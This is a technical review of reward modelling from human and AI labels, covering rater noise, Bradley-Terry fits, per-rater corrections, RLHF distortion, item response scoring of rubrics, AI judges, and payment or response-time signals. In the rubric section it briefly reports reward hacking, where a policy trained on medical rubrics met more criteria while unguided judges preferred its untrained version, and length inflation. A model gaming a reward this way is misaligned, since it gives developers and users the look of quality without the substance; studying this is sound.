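| 1 | 2 | 1.11 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.79 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.76 | 1.10 |

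For very small gaps, the pooled reward reflects the raters' average discrimination, but for large gaps, careless raters make nearly all the mistakes and so determine the fitted value. If half the raters choose at random, the better response can win at most 75% of the time, which limits every fitted gap to log 3, or about 1.10.

Careless labels also carry less information. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* models the log-odds of a choice as the true gap between the two responses multiplied by the person's attention, plus a default tendency to pick one side. When attention is low, the information in a label grows with the square of attention, so someone half as attentive must give about four times as many labels to show which of two similar responses is better.

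In that model, attention can vary from pair to pair, so the reward cannot be identified from the choices. For any proposed rewards and any amounts of attention, some set of default tendencies reproduces the choice probabilities exactly. A usable model has to restrict how attention varies. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) does this by adding a quality parameter for each rater to the Bradley-Terry model.

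### Predicting consistency from a rater's profile

Many annotators give too few labels for a precise estimate of their own discrimination. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, predict it from facts about the rater, such as age, education and familiarity with language models. If *x* describes the rater, their model is

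P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*s*(*x*)(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

The reward *r* is a weighted sum of embedding features and is the same for everyone. The scale function *s*(*x*), called rationality, serves as the discrimination. A rater with a scale of zero chooses at random, and one with a negative scale tends to choose the worse response.

As with any discrimination parameter, doubling *s* and halving the rewards would change nothing. To prevent this, the model sets

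*s*(*x*) = ψ<sub>0</sub>(*x*) + γ·ψ(*x*),

where ψ<sub>0</sub> and ψ are known functions of the rater's profile and only the weights γ are free. Because ψ<sub>0</sub> has a fixed weight of 1, doubling the whole function is no longer possible by doubling γ. This requires that ψ<sub>0</sub> isn't zero for everyone, which Liu and colleagues call essential. It also requires that ψ<sub>0</sub> isn't a weighted sum of the functions in ψ, since γ could then make up the difference. A later assumption in the paper, that the labels carry information about every combination of parameters, rules this case out. The fixed weight is only a convention for the unit, like setting the noise to 1.

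Estimation also requires the embedding differences between compared responses to vary in every direction, and the profile features must do the same. The algorithm alternates between improving the reward weights and improving γ, because the loss is convex in each but not in both together. If it starts close enough to the true parameter values and the two sets of parameters interact only weakly, the squared error eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons. In simulations with 200 to 600 comparisons, the 95% confidence intervals for the parameters contained the true values about 95% of the time.

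Liu and colleagues then fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM. They derived the binary labels from people's scores by treating the higher-scored response as preferred. People aged 55 to 64 had a scale 0.28 higher than the baseline age group's. Being somewhat familiar with language models added 0.20, while fluent English added only 0.009. All three effects were statistically significant.

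The intervals, such as 0.277 to 0.289 for the oldest of these groups, are probably too narrow. The theory treats the comparisons as independent, but the same person supplied many of them, and one scored response can appear in several pairs.

It is also doubtful that the scale measures rationality. Suppose that, among equally consistent annotators, 80% like short answers and 20% like long ones. The shared reward will favour short answers. If the profile features distinguish the two groups, the model will give the minority a low or negative scale.

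The paper's main practical test compared choosing the best of up to 128 responses by estimated reward with choosing by the lower end of the reward's confidence interval. Using the lower end gave higher scores in 17 of 20 comparisons, though the scores came from another reward model rather than human judges. Both methods used the same rater-aware reward, so the test doesn't show whether modelling the raters improved the reward.

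### A slope and an offset for each rater

PEBS, the method that Raj proposes, keeps the pooled reward model and adjusts its output for each person afterwards. It works with scores from 0 to 100 and assumes that rater *j* gives a response the score

*α*<sub>j</sub>*r* + *β*<sub>j</sub> + noise,

where *r* is the reward model's output. The slope *α*<sub>j</sub> shows how far the person spreads scores out, and the offset *β*<sub>j</sub> shows how generous they are. A person with few scores would get an unreliable line, so PEBS moves each slope and offset towards the population average. The weight on the person's own estimate is

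τ² / (τ² + *V*),

where τ² is the variance of the true values between people and *V* is the sampling variance of this person's estimate. With Raj's figures for PRISM, a person's own offset gets a weight of about 0.56 after six scores and 0.86 after thirty.

Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM users. With one line for everyone, the typical error in predicting a held-out score was 25.5 points. Fitting a separate line for each person, without the adjustment towards the average, reduced the error to 23.7. PEBS reduced it to 23.3, which is 8.58% below the shared line. The reduction was 5.88% when Raj held out whole conversations. Predictions got worse for about 28% of people. Raj recommends using the shared line until a person has given five scores.

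The method didn't change how often the model picked the response a person preferred, which stayed at 68.34%. Changing positive slopes and offsets couldn't have improved this figure, because the same person scored both responses in a pair and a line with a positive slope keeps their order. One user's slope was slightly negative, but this didn't affect the measured accuracy.

Most of the gain came from offsets. Adjusting them alone lowered the error by 7.46%, while adjusting only the slopes lowered it by 0.74%. The offset gain appeared even when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information about the responses. It therefore shows that some people score higher than others, but is little evidence that the rewards are right. An offset cancels when a person chooses between two responses, so most of this improvement wouldn't carry over to those choices. Offsets are more like the cutoffs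 in yes/no verdicts, which are lower for generous people.

Slopes can matter for choices because they change the predicted probabilities. On held-out pairs, the Bradley-Terry loss fell by 5.7% on average but hardly changed for the typical pair. Raj attributes the improvement to a minority of users with unusual offsets. But a user's offset cancels out of the difference between two of their scores, so the slopes are a more likely explanation.

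The test closest to binary choices used MultiPref, which contains five-point preferences between two responses. A formula that had forecast the gain on four sets of scores to within 0.2 percentage points predicted a gain of 18% on MultiPref, but the actual gain was 0.47%. Raj attributes the error to the formula's assumption of bell-shaped variation, which ordered categories don't satisfy.

PEBS also failed with some families of language model. With a reward model trained to predict coherence, it increased the error by 171% on Llama-3-8B and by 110% on Yi-1.5-34B, but reduced it by 42% on Phi-3-medium. The result for Mistral-Small-22B was inconclusive. These tests used five scoring criteria, such as coherence and verbosity, in place of five raters. They suggest that the method's performance depends on the underlying reward model, but they don't show that it fails with human raters on those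 models.

Raj's results also cast doubt on using profiles to predict how people rate. Age, gender, region, education, politics and English fluency explained almost none of the differences in slopes and offsets on PRISM. Only gender's effect on offsets survived correction for multiple tests, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. This doesn't strictly contradict the age effect Liu and colleagues found, because discrimination in choices depends on noise as well as slope. Older annotators could judge more consistently than others without spreading their scores wider. Still, a significant difference between groups can leave most of the variation between individuals unexplained.

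### When raters want different answers

A slope and an offset for each person correct for differences in how people use a scale, but not for differences in which answers they want. Pooling people's choices to fit one reward can also produce cyclic preferences.

It is hard to tell how common such differences are. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared experts with crowd workers on MultiPref, where two people from each group judged every pair. It reduced their five-point answers to a win or a tie. On the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too, the groups named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. If the groups had identical tastes and everyone independently chose the better response 80% of the time, they would still name opposite winners in about 11% of the pairs on which both groups were unanimous. The 9.2% is therefore weak evidence of a difference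 between experts and crowd workers. Over the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed on half the pairs, so recording only which group a label came from would lose much of the variation.

Both groups' labels ranked the six language models in the dataset in the same order. Jha warns that this wouldn't hold for larger leaderboards, and estimates an 86% chance that changing the annotators would change the rank of at least one of ten models. A reward model learns from individual pairs, so averages over whole language models are weak evidence of how changing the annotators would affect it. Jha only conjectures that the groups' disagreements matter for reward models.

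Pooled choices can't be used to determine which mixture of people made them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that hidden types of annotator can't be identified from choices between two responses, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) work out how much worse off users could be as a result. They note that correlations between the same person's choices might help, but a developer can use them only if the data record who made each choice.

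In their model, every user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response. A user chooses A over B with probability

1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*u*<sub>A</sub> − *u*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

The number *a* is the same for all users. Gölz and colleagues call it the Bradley-Terry temperature, but here a higher value means more consistent choices, so it works like discrimination. If people choose a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, *a* is about 4.6.

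Suppose 19% of users value A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 81% value A at 0 and B at 0.1. With this *a*, the first group chooses A 99% of the time and the second chooses it 39% of the time. Overall, the choices split evenly, even though A's average utility is 0.19 and B's is 0.08. The first group's preference is ten times as strong, but its members can't choose A more than 100% of the time. If A were mixed in with many responses like B, choices would split evenly on every pair, and no method could identify A from one choice per user.

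The distortion of a training method measures this loss. For one population, the loss is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method produces. The distortion is the largest such ratio over all possible populations, assuming unlimited labels. A distortion of 1 means that the method always achieves the highest achievable average utility, while a distortion of 3 means that users could end up with only a third of it.

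The bounds depend on

*h* = (*a*/2) × (1 + e<sup>−*a*</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−*a*</sup>),

which is 2.34 when *a* is 4.6. Besides RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, Gölz and colleagues study Nash learning. It fits no reward and instead looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other permitted policy.

| Method | No limit on leaving the starting policy | With a limit on KL divergence |
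|---|---|---|
| Any method, one choice per user | At least *h* | At least *h* |
| Nash learning | Exactly *h* | Exactly *h* |
| RLHF and DPO | More than *h* and at most *h*²; at least about *a* when *a* is large | Can grow exponentially with *a*; unlimited for some ways of pairing responses |

The quantity *h* is the slope of the logistic curve at its centre divided by its average slope from 0 to *a*. If the curve were a straight line, the share of people choosing A would depend only on the two average utilities, and pooling would lose nothing. The curve is nearly straight when *a* is small, and *h* is only 1.08 at *a* = 1. Noisier choices therefore reduce the worst-case loss, as long as there are enough of them to average out the noise.

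A limit on KL divergence from the starting policy makes the problem worse for RLHF. In an example with three responses and *a* = 4.6, 96% of users value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while the other 4% value only B, at 1. B beats C in 4.9% of comparisons and A beats C in 4.4%, so if nearly all the comparisons involve C, the fitted reward puts B above A. Yet A would win 69% of direct comparisons with B, and its average utility is nearly five times B's. This error would be harmless if the policy could switch to C, but if the starting policy almost never produces C, the KL limit may leave the policy to choose between A and B, and it will choose B.

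A worst-case bound doesn't show how much users lose in practice, or that Nash learning would serve a particular population better than RLHF. The exponential bound relies on comparisons very different from what the starting policy produces. If annotators compared samples from that policy, the only known lower bound for RLHF would be the one without a KL limit, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion could be. The analysis also treats each prompt separately, so it omits whatever a reward model learns from similar prompts. It assumes that averaging different people's utilities on a common scale from 0 to 1 is meaningful, which their choices can't confirm.

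### When one rater changes

Recording who gave each label isn't enough if a rater's standards change. A rater whose cutoff is −2 in the morning and +2 in the afternoon produces the same pooled pass rates as the lenient and strict raters above, so a model with one strictness per rater would compress the scale in the same way. If the developer also sends newer versions of the policy to be labelled in the afternoon, the stricter cutoff could look like a decline in quality.

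Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that the stress of reading distressing material for long periods may lead annotators to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. If a fraction *f* of the labels comes from annotators under this stress, and the stress raises their probability of choosing such a response by δ, the pooled probability rises by *f*δ.

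With *f* = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.53, and the fitted reward gap rises by 0.12. This multiplies the odds of the favoured response by 1.13 when the KL penalty coefficient is 1, and by 3.3 when it is 0.1. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the values of *f* and δ for illustration and have no measurements of either.

Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift. If the changes were independent across people and averaged to zero, they would mostly add noise. But people who work for the same contractor on the same material may change in the same direction. This shared shift could also pass the check on triples of choices. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* proves that the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly when everyone pays equal attention and the default tendency in each pair is the difference between two fixed bonuses, one for each response.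 The fitted reward for a response is then its true reward, in the model's units, plus its bonus. If stressed annotators give every validating response the same bonus, that bonus can't be distinguished from quality using the choices alone.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk didn't test whether any of this happens. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they have no data on people who compare responses. They propose looking for changes within a working session and for simultaneous changes among annotators working under the same conditions, which requires timestamps and rater identities. Their planned pilot would use answers from three versions of one language model to test whether their measures of emotional style are reliable. They say it couldn't show that the raters' state caused any differences.

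## Do item response scores make better rewards?

When a rubric has several yes/no criteria, developers usually turn the verdicts into a reward by adding them up. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula, which multiplies the score on each criterion by a weight and sums the results. Two responses can therefore get the same reward even if one met the hardest criterion and the other met the easiest.

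*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) treats each criterion as a test question and each response as an examinee. Its method, Rubric Response Theory, estimates the quality level that best explains a response's whole pattern of passes and fails, and uses that level as the reward.

### From a pattern of verdicts to a score

Each criterion *j* has a difficulty *b*<sub>j</sub> and a discrimination *a*<sub>j</sub>. A response of quality θ passes it with probability Φ(*a*<sub>j</sub>(θ − *b*<sub>j</sub>)). Before seeing any verdicts, the model assumes that quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward is the value of θ that maximises the product of

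- e<sup>−θ²/2</sup>, which comes from the assumed bell curve,
- Φ(*a*<sub>j</sub>(θ − *b*<sub>j</sub>)) for every criterion the response passed, and
- 1 − Φ(*a*<sub>j</sub>(θ − *b*<sub>j</sub>)) for every criterion it failed.

The bell curve keeps the reward finite when a response passes everything, and it fixes the unit of the scale.

Each prompt has its own rubric, and training samples only eight responses per prompt, too few to estimate each criterion's difficulty and discrimination well. A small neural network therefore predicts both from an embedding of the prompt and the criterion, so it also works for new criteria. At each training step, the method scores the new responses with the current estimates, then adjusts the network slightly to fit the new verdicts. A penalty pulls the discriminations towards 1.

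### Two responses with one pass each

Suppose a rubric has two criteria, both with a discrimination of 1. Their difficulties are 2 and 0, so a response of average quality passes the harder one 2% of the time and the easier one half the time. The last two columns of the table show the rewards if both criteria were two units easier.

| Criteria passed | Normal curve, difficulties 2 and 0 | Logistic curve, difficulties 2 and 0 | Normal curve, difficulties 0 and −2 | Logistic curve, difficulties 0 and −2 |
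|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.52 | −0.46 | −1.39 | −1.00 |
| Only the easier | 0.43 | 0.28 | −0.43 | −0.28 |
| Only the harder | 0.62 | 0.28 | −0.62 | −0.28 |
| Both | 1.39 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

With equal discriminations, the logistic curve gives the Rasch model, in which only the number of passes matters, so the two responses with one pass tie. The normal curve can separate them because it gives more weight to surprising verdicts. With difficulties of 2 and 0, the response that passed only the harder criterion gets the higher reward, because its pass is surprising. With difficulties of 0 and −2, it gets the lower reward, because its failure on the easier criterion is surprising. With difficulties of 1 and −1, the two responses tie.

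If the discriminations differ, the logistic curve still ranks responses by a weighted sum of the verdicts, but the weights are the estimated discriminations instead of the rubric author's points. Yazdani and colleagues chose the normal curve because it lets difficulty affect the ranking. They prove that, if their model is right and the criteria differ, no fixed set of points can use the verdicts as efficiently as possible at every level of quality. Points proportional to the discriminations would do so under the logistic curve, so this argument against fixed points depends on the choice of curve.

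The evidence for the normal curve is weak. The researchers measured how often each fitted model gave a randomly chosen pass a higher probability of passing than a randomly chosen fail. The normal curve did so 87.1% of the time, the logistic 86.3%, and the complementary log-log, an asymmetric curve, 87.2%. Under the asymmetric curve, a response that passes only the easier of two equally discriminating criteria always scores higher than one that passes only the harder. Three curves that predict the verdicts about equally well therefore rank the same two responses in three different ways.

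In a test on real verdicts with all discriminations set to 1, the choice between the normal and logistic curves affected only pairs of responses with equal pass counts. The normal curve separated 83% of these pairs on medical prompts and 39% on science prompts, and neither curve reversed the order of a pair with unequal counts. But GRPO can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in advantage. If four responses in a group pass only the harder criterion and four pass only the easier one, summed verdicts give all eight an advantage of 0. The normal curve gives four an advantage of 1 and the other four −1, although their scores differ by only 0.19.

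### Training results

Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, on four sets of prompts with rubrics, using yes/no verdicts from GPT-5.5. Before training, the model met 71.0% of the criteria, averaged over the four sets. Training on summed points raised this to 73.4%, and training on item response scores raised it to 75.1%, a difference of 1.7 points. The difference was the same on the weighted point score, which training on summed points optimises directly. When the researchers grouped criteria from the medical and science prompts by difficulty, item response scores did better by 2.8 to 5.6 points in seven of the eight groups, including every group of medium difficulty or harder.

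Each condition had only one training run, and the paper's confidence intervals cover variation between prompts, not between runs. The advantage disappeared with two other models. Item response scores reached 59.2% against 59.4% for summed points on Qwen3.5-2B, and 53.8% against 53.7% on Llama-3.1-8B. The 1.7-point advantage may therefore reflect chance variation between runs or something particular to one model.

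The researchers also hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the others. Using the same measure as before, accuracy was 79.5% with estimated discriminations and 79.4% with all discriminations set to 1, so letting discrimination vary added almost nothing. Averaging the other verdicts gave 69.3%. Most of this ten-point gap comes from knowing which criteria are hard, and that doesn't help identify the better response. When the test compared only verdicts on the same criterion, all three methods scored 65.8%, so the item response model was no better than an average at telling good responses from bad ones.

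Another comparison supports this. When the difficulties came from observed pass rates and every discrimination was set to 1, training reached 73.4% to 73.6%, about the same as with summed points. The gain on Qwen3.5-4B therefore depended on the network that reads the criteria. This isn't a clean test of the item response formula, though, because the conversion from pass rates limited every difficulty to between −1 and 1.

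The case for using item response scores to save labels is stronger. The method picks the criterion that would provide the most information about the eight responses together, usually one with a high discrimination and a difficulty near their estimated quality. It then collects the verdicts, updates the quality estimates and repeats. Judging half the criteria this way gave a result within 0.1 points of summed points with every criterion judged. On the medical and science prompts, it cut requests to the judge by 49%. Training on summed points with a random half of the criteria lowered the result by 2.3 points. Adaptive tests for people choose questions the same way. The saving could be worth more with human annotators, whose verdicts cost more.

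Meeting more criteria doesn't necessarily make a response better. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model trained on medical rubrics with its starting version. AI judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but AI judges without it preferred the starting version on 78.4%. Yazdani and colleagues report no such comparison, but they do report an encouraging result about length. On Qwen3.5-2B, the typical response became 22% longer with item response scores and 134% longer with summed points, although the two versions met almost the same share of criteria.

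The worked example applies to human verdicts too, because it depends only on the pattern of passes and fails. The training results may not carry over, since GPT-5.5 applied one standard to every response. With a group of annotators, the model would need a strictness parameter for each person, as in Sachdeva and Boudol's model of hate speech ratings.

### What item response models show about AI judges

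*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park et al., 2026) examines the judges themselves. Seven AI models rated summaries, chatbot replies and generated images. Each model repeated its ratings with three slightly altered prompts, which contained spelling mistakes, extra line breaks or synonyms. In the fitted item response model, each version of the prompt acts as a test question with its own discrimination and cutoffs. Most ratings had three to eleven grades, but two criteria for chatbot replies had yes/no answers.

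A judge's reliability is the share of variation in its estimated scores that comes from differences between responses rather than uncertainty in the estimates. A common minimum is 0.7. Reliability was lowest, at 0.34 to 0.53, for the yes/no criterion of whether a reply was understandable. The other yes/no criterion, whether the reply used a given fact, had a reliability of 0.70 to 0.73. Switching three criteria from three grades to five raised their reliability from 0.57–0.87 to at least 0.90.

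A reliable AI judge can still measure the wrong thing. For images, the judges' reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, but their ratings had almost no correlation with human ratings, which Choi and colleagues call a validity gap. For text, the judges' estimated scores generally rose with the human scores but at a different rate. Choi and colleagues call this a calibration mismatch and think rescaling might partly correct it. Human ratings were necessary to find the problem with images because small changes to a prompt can't reveal a bias that a judge has with every wording.

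Choi and colleagues also compared the distance between the highest-rated and lowest-rated items on each scale. It was greater for AI judges than for people in nearly every case, by a factor of up to 4.4, and the researchers conclude that AI judges perceive larger differences in quality. But they fixed the unit of each judge's scale separately, by assuming that quality has a standard deviation of 1, so the ratio compares distances in standard deviations and doesn't show who perceives larger differences.

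*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) notes that studies like this one mainly test whether AI judges are reliable and agree with people. It instead examines whether the same cases are hard for people and AI judges after accounting for what a fitted model can explain.

### Distortions of the measurement model

The choice of curve also affects how strongly an unexpected failure pulls down the quality estimate. Suppose a response lies three units above the difficulty of a criterion with a discrimination of 1, so it should pass 99.9% of the time. Failing this criterion pulls the estimate down about four times as strongly as failing one with an even chance of a pass under the normal curve, but less than twice as strongly under the logistic curve. Most such failures would be the judge's mistakes, since they should occur only 0.1% of the time, while GPT-5.5's individual verdicts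 differed from the majority of three repeated verdicts 1.3% of the time. Yazdani and colleagues tried allowing for such mistakes with curves that level off below 100%, but these curves did not predict the verdicts better. Human annotators may well make more mistakes than GPT-5.5, and the normal curve would weight their mistakes just as heavily.

The model also places every criterion on a single scale. Suppose most of a medical rubric concerns completeness, but one criterion forbids recommending a dangerous dose. If dangerous doses are no more common in incomplete answers than in complete ones, the dose criterion will get a low discrimination. With a discrimination of 0.25 and a pass rate of 84%, it would count just over a quarter as much as a criterion with a discrimination of 1 and a pass rate of 50%, even if the rubric's author gave it the most points.

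Criteria can also conflict, as when complete answers tend to exceed a length limit. The method cannot represent such conflicts because it requires positive discriminations. Yazdani and colleagues restrict their claims to rubrics whose criteria all reflect one quality, and suggest using several quality scales for other rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead groups criteria into dimensions and requires a response to meet the criteria within each dimension jointly, so that it can't make up for a serious failure with easy points elsewhere in the same dimension.

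When verdicts are dependent, the model counts the same evidence more than once. In a rubric with one criterion of difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, passing it gives a reward of 0.51. Adding an exact copy of the criterion raises the reward to 0.77 without adding any information. Summed verdicts have the same problem. In the rubrics that Yazdani and colleagues tested, the fitted quality explained 73% to 85% of the dependence between criteria. Among the pairs with the most similar wording, 14% to 24% still overlapped more than the model allowed, compared with 10% to 12% expected by chance. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes dropping criteria at random during training to reduce reward hacking, but dropping one of two near-copies would leave the other in the rubric.

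A judge's bias can also make all its verdicts on a response correlated. Yazdani and colleagues simulated a judge that was too lenient with long responses, then measured how far the errors changed the GRPO advantages. Item response scores did worse than a simple count of passes in all 19 settings, but they did better in all 19 when the errors affected only 30% of the criteria. Both methods were compared against the count from error-free verdicts, which favours counting.

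Finally, the parameters drift as the policy changes. The model fixes average quality at 0, so when the policy improves, the network's estimates of the criteria's difficulty fall. If the policy improved by two units and the network fully adjusted, the difficulties in the worked example would move from 2 and 0 to 0 and −2. The response that passed only the harder criterion would then go from the higher reward to the lower one, although neither response had changed. Freezing the network avoids this but leaves its parameters out of date. In the experiments with Qwen3.5-4B, updating the network instead raised the final result by 0.5 points.

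Human annotators' strictness and consistency can also change as they rate. According to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), existing models usually assume that neither depends on the order in which a rater judges items.

### Comparing and combining the methods

| | Summed verdicts | Item response scores | Embedding-based scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | A verdict on every criterion for each response | Several verdicts per response, and enough data to estimate the parameters | One label per response or pair, but thousands of labels in total |
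| What fixes the unit | The points in the rubric | The assumed spread of quality, or the judgment noise | Judgment noise if the labels determine a finite fit; otherwise the training settings |
| Coverage of new responses | Each needs a full set of verdicts | Each needs verdicts, but often fewer | Any response, without new labels |
| Typical failure | Ties between responses that differ in quality | Little weight on criteria that don't follow the shared quality | Wrong scores for responses whose embeddings hide a decisive difference |

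A developer can combine item response and embedding-based scores by letting a score head supply the quality in the item response formula. If *x* is the embedding of a response and *r*(*x*) is its score, then

P(yes on criterion *j*) = F(*a*<sub>j</sub>(*r*(*x*) − *b*<sub>j</sub>)).

Fitting the score head and the criterion parameters together would pool verdicts across similar responses, so each response would need only a few. The combined model could also score new responses that have no verdicts. It would keep the weaknesses of both methods, because it would still assume a single underlying quality and couldn't separate responses with nearly the same embedding.

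A reward model can also predict the verdicts themselves. The one in *RLBFF* reads a prompt, a response and a principle such as clarity, and its score is the log-odds of "yes". The researchers kept only principles that matched in meaning across all of a response's annotators. This model scored 83.6% on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, compared with 78.5% for a Bradley-Terry model trained on data from the same prompts and responses. A developer could use it to predict a verdict on each criterion of a rubric and then apply the item response formula. But one model would make all the predictions, so they would share its blind spots and be less independent than the formula assumes.

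The embedding-based score could also serve as a starting estimate that actual verdicts then correct. Suppose the score head predicts a quality of 1, with a typical error of 1, and the criteria have difficulties of 2 and 0 as before. Under the normal curve, passing both criteria raises the estimate to 1.92, passing neither lowers it to 0.08, and passing only one leaves it at 1. If the developer instead assumed a typical error of 0.5, passing both would raise the estimate only to 1.36, and passing neither would lower it only to 0.64. The developer would therefore need to check the score head's accuracy on new labels before deciding how far the verdicts should move its predictions.

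## What extra information fixes what binary labels leave open?

Developers have to collect information beyond binary labels if they want to set the zero, unit and spacing of a reward scale without relying on conventions or an assumed curve. The table shows which of these each kind of information can fix. The size of a unit is always a convention, so a unit counts as fixed here if it is the same for every prompt or rater.

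| Extra information | Zero | Unit | Spacing | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments for improvements | No | Yes | Yes | An extra dollar is always worth the same |
| Signals of strength, such as response times | No | Yes, across the prompts they rank | Yes, with enough responses | The signal rises with the gap in quality |
| Grades | Only for single responses | Yes | Only with an assumed curve | A grade means the same for every prompt and rater |
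| Shared anchor responses | Yes | Across raters, with two anchors | No | Raters judge anchors as they judge everything else |

### What people would pay for a better answer

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* first proves that choices can't always identify the best model. Suppose two versions of a model differ on two prompts. The first version gives the better medical answer and the second writes the better essay. One developer prefers the first version because the medical answer matters more to them, and another prefers the second because the essay does. Both would choose the same response on each prompt, so their data are identical. Any training method would therefore give them the same model, which would be wrong for one of them.

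The theorem covers only labels that record the true order without noise. Noisy choices contain information about distance, so the proof doesn't apply to Bradley-Terry rewards, which the paper argues against separately. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer with no obvious spelling error to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone would prefer accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. If both shares are 99%, both reward gaps are 4.6, even though the difference in medical advice matters more. Collecting more choices wouldn't help, because judgment noise sets the unit of reward for each prompt. The theorem's conclusion therefore extends to noisy choices, unless how consistently people choose happens to track how much the difference matters.

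The proposed remedy is to ask annotators for the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. If *w* is the payment for moving from response A to response B, training minimises the sum of

(*r*<sub>B</sub> − *r*<sub>A</sub> − *w*)².

If people would pay $1 to move from A to B and $3 to move from B to C, the rewards for A, B and C could be 0, 1 and 4. This spacing doesn't rely on a link function. The zero point remains open because each payment measures only the difference between two responses. The researchers prove that with payments for every pair of responses, maximising the average reward finds the most preferred model among those the developer can train.

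The proof assumes that each additional dollar has the same value, so an improvement worth $10 matters twice as much as one worth $5. This seems reasonable for small sums. A developer could check this assumption by also asking for the payment from A to C, which should be $4.

The annotators stated amounts but never paid them. The researchers cite evidence that real and hypothetical amounts are not very different. If people exaggerated every amount by the same factor, only the unit would change. It would be worse if they exaggerated more for safety than for style because they felt they ought to care about safety.

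Annotators also differ in how freely they spend, so the researchers suggest dividing each annotator's payments by their standard deviation. This scaling assumes that all annotators saw equally important improvements. It would shrink the payments too much for an annotator who got mostly medical prompts.

### How well payments worked

Five annotators gave more than 25,000 payments for pairs of responses from two public datasets. Each payment label took about 6–10% longer than a plain choice. Only one annotator judged each pair in the training data, and on a small separate set their agreement was about 67%.

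The researchers compared a model trained on payments with one trained on choices from the same data. On held-out pairs, the first model's squared error in predicting payments was 55.92% lower. They take this as evidence that payments contain information about preference strength, but the result doesn't establish that. If annotators paid $1 or $3 with equal probability for any better response, a model trained on payments would learn to predict $2, with a squared error of 1. A model trained on choices that gave every pair a gap of 3 would have an average squared error of 2. The first model's error would be 50% lower, even though neither model's predictions would show which improvements matter more.

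The researchers also found that payments cluster more tightly than a logistic distribution, and they treat this as evidence against Bradley-Terry. But Bradley-Terry assumes logistic noise within each comparison. The payments also reflect real differences between pairs, so their overall distribution need not be logistic even if the model is correct.

The most direct test compared two models that differed on only three prompts. Annotators gave a choice and a payment for each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on payments favoured the model they preferred, or either model if they liked both equally, in 90% of 401 cases. Training on choices, which here means counting how many prompts each model won, did so in 83%. This is good evidence that payments help with trade-offs between prompts. However, the same person supplied the payments and the overall verdict, and the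 test didn't require predicting anything about new responses.

In a second experiment, an existing reward model supplied exact reward differences in place of payments. Training on these differences gave a 50% higher average reward than training on their signs alone. The experiment used no human judgments, so it shows the value of perfect information about preference strength.

The third experiment trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on the real payments.

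| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ordered correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified each pair as differing in substance or style. The pattern fits the theory, since payments shifted training towards improvements that people valued more. But both trained models ordered the held-out pairs barely better than chance. The figures in the first row became 50% and 65% with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and both fell to 34% with a stronger one. The penalty therefore affected the results at least as much as the kind of label did.

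### What response times reveal

People usually decide faster when one option is clearly better. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) uses this pattern to infer preferences from choices without assuming a shape for the noise. In its model, a person perceives a difference *D* between two options on each occasion. The sign of *D* determines the choice, and larger differences produce faster choices, though the model doesn't specify how much faster.

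Suppose *D* is +1 on 60% of occasions, when the person chooses A, and −2 on the other 40%, when the person chooses B. The person chooses A more often, but B is better by 0.2 on average. This is visible in the response times, because the person chooses B faster than A.

The general rule is that A is at least as good as B if, for every time limit, the person chooses A within that limit at least as often as B. The choices of A made within a given limit are those where *D* exceeds some level *d*, and the choices of B are those where *D* is below −*d*. If *D* is above *d* at least as often as it is below −*d* for every *d*, the average of *D* can't be negative.

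If the noise is symmetric, response times also show which of two gaps is larger. Suppose a person chooses C over A 80% of the time, and the difference *D* in C's favor averages *m*. By symmetry, *D* is above 2*m* as often as it is below 0, which is 20% of the time. Larger differences produce faster choices, so the choices made when *D* is above 2*m* are the fastest quarter of all choices of C. The cutoff time for that quarter therefore corresponds to a difference of 2*m*. For a pair in which C beats B 90% of the time, the equivalent cutoff is for the fastest ninth. If the cutoff is three seconds against A and two seconds against B, C leads B by more than it leads A, so A is better than B. If the noise also has the same distribution in every pair, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues can predict exactly how often the person would choose A over B, without assuming a logistic or normal curve.

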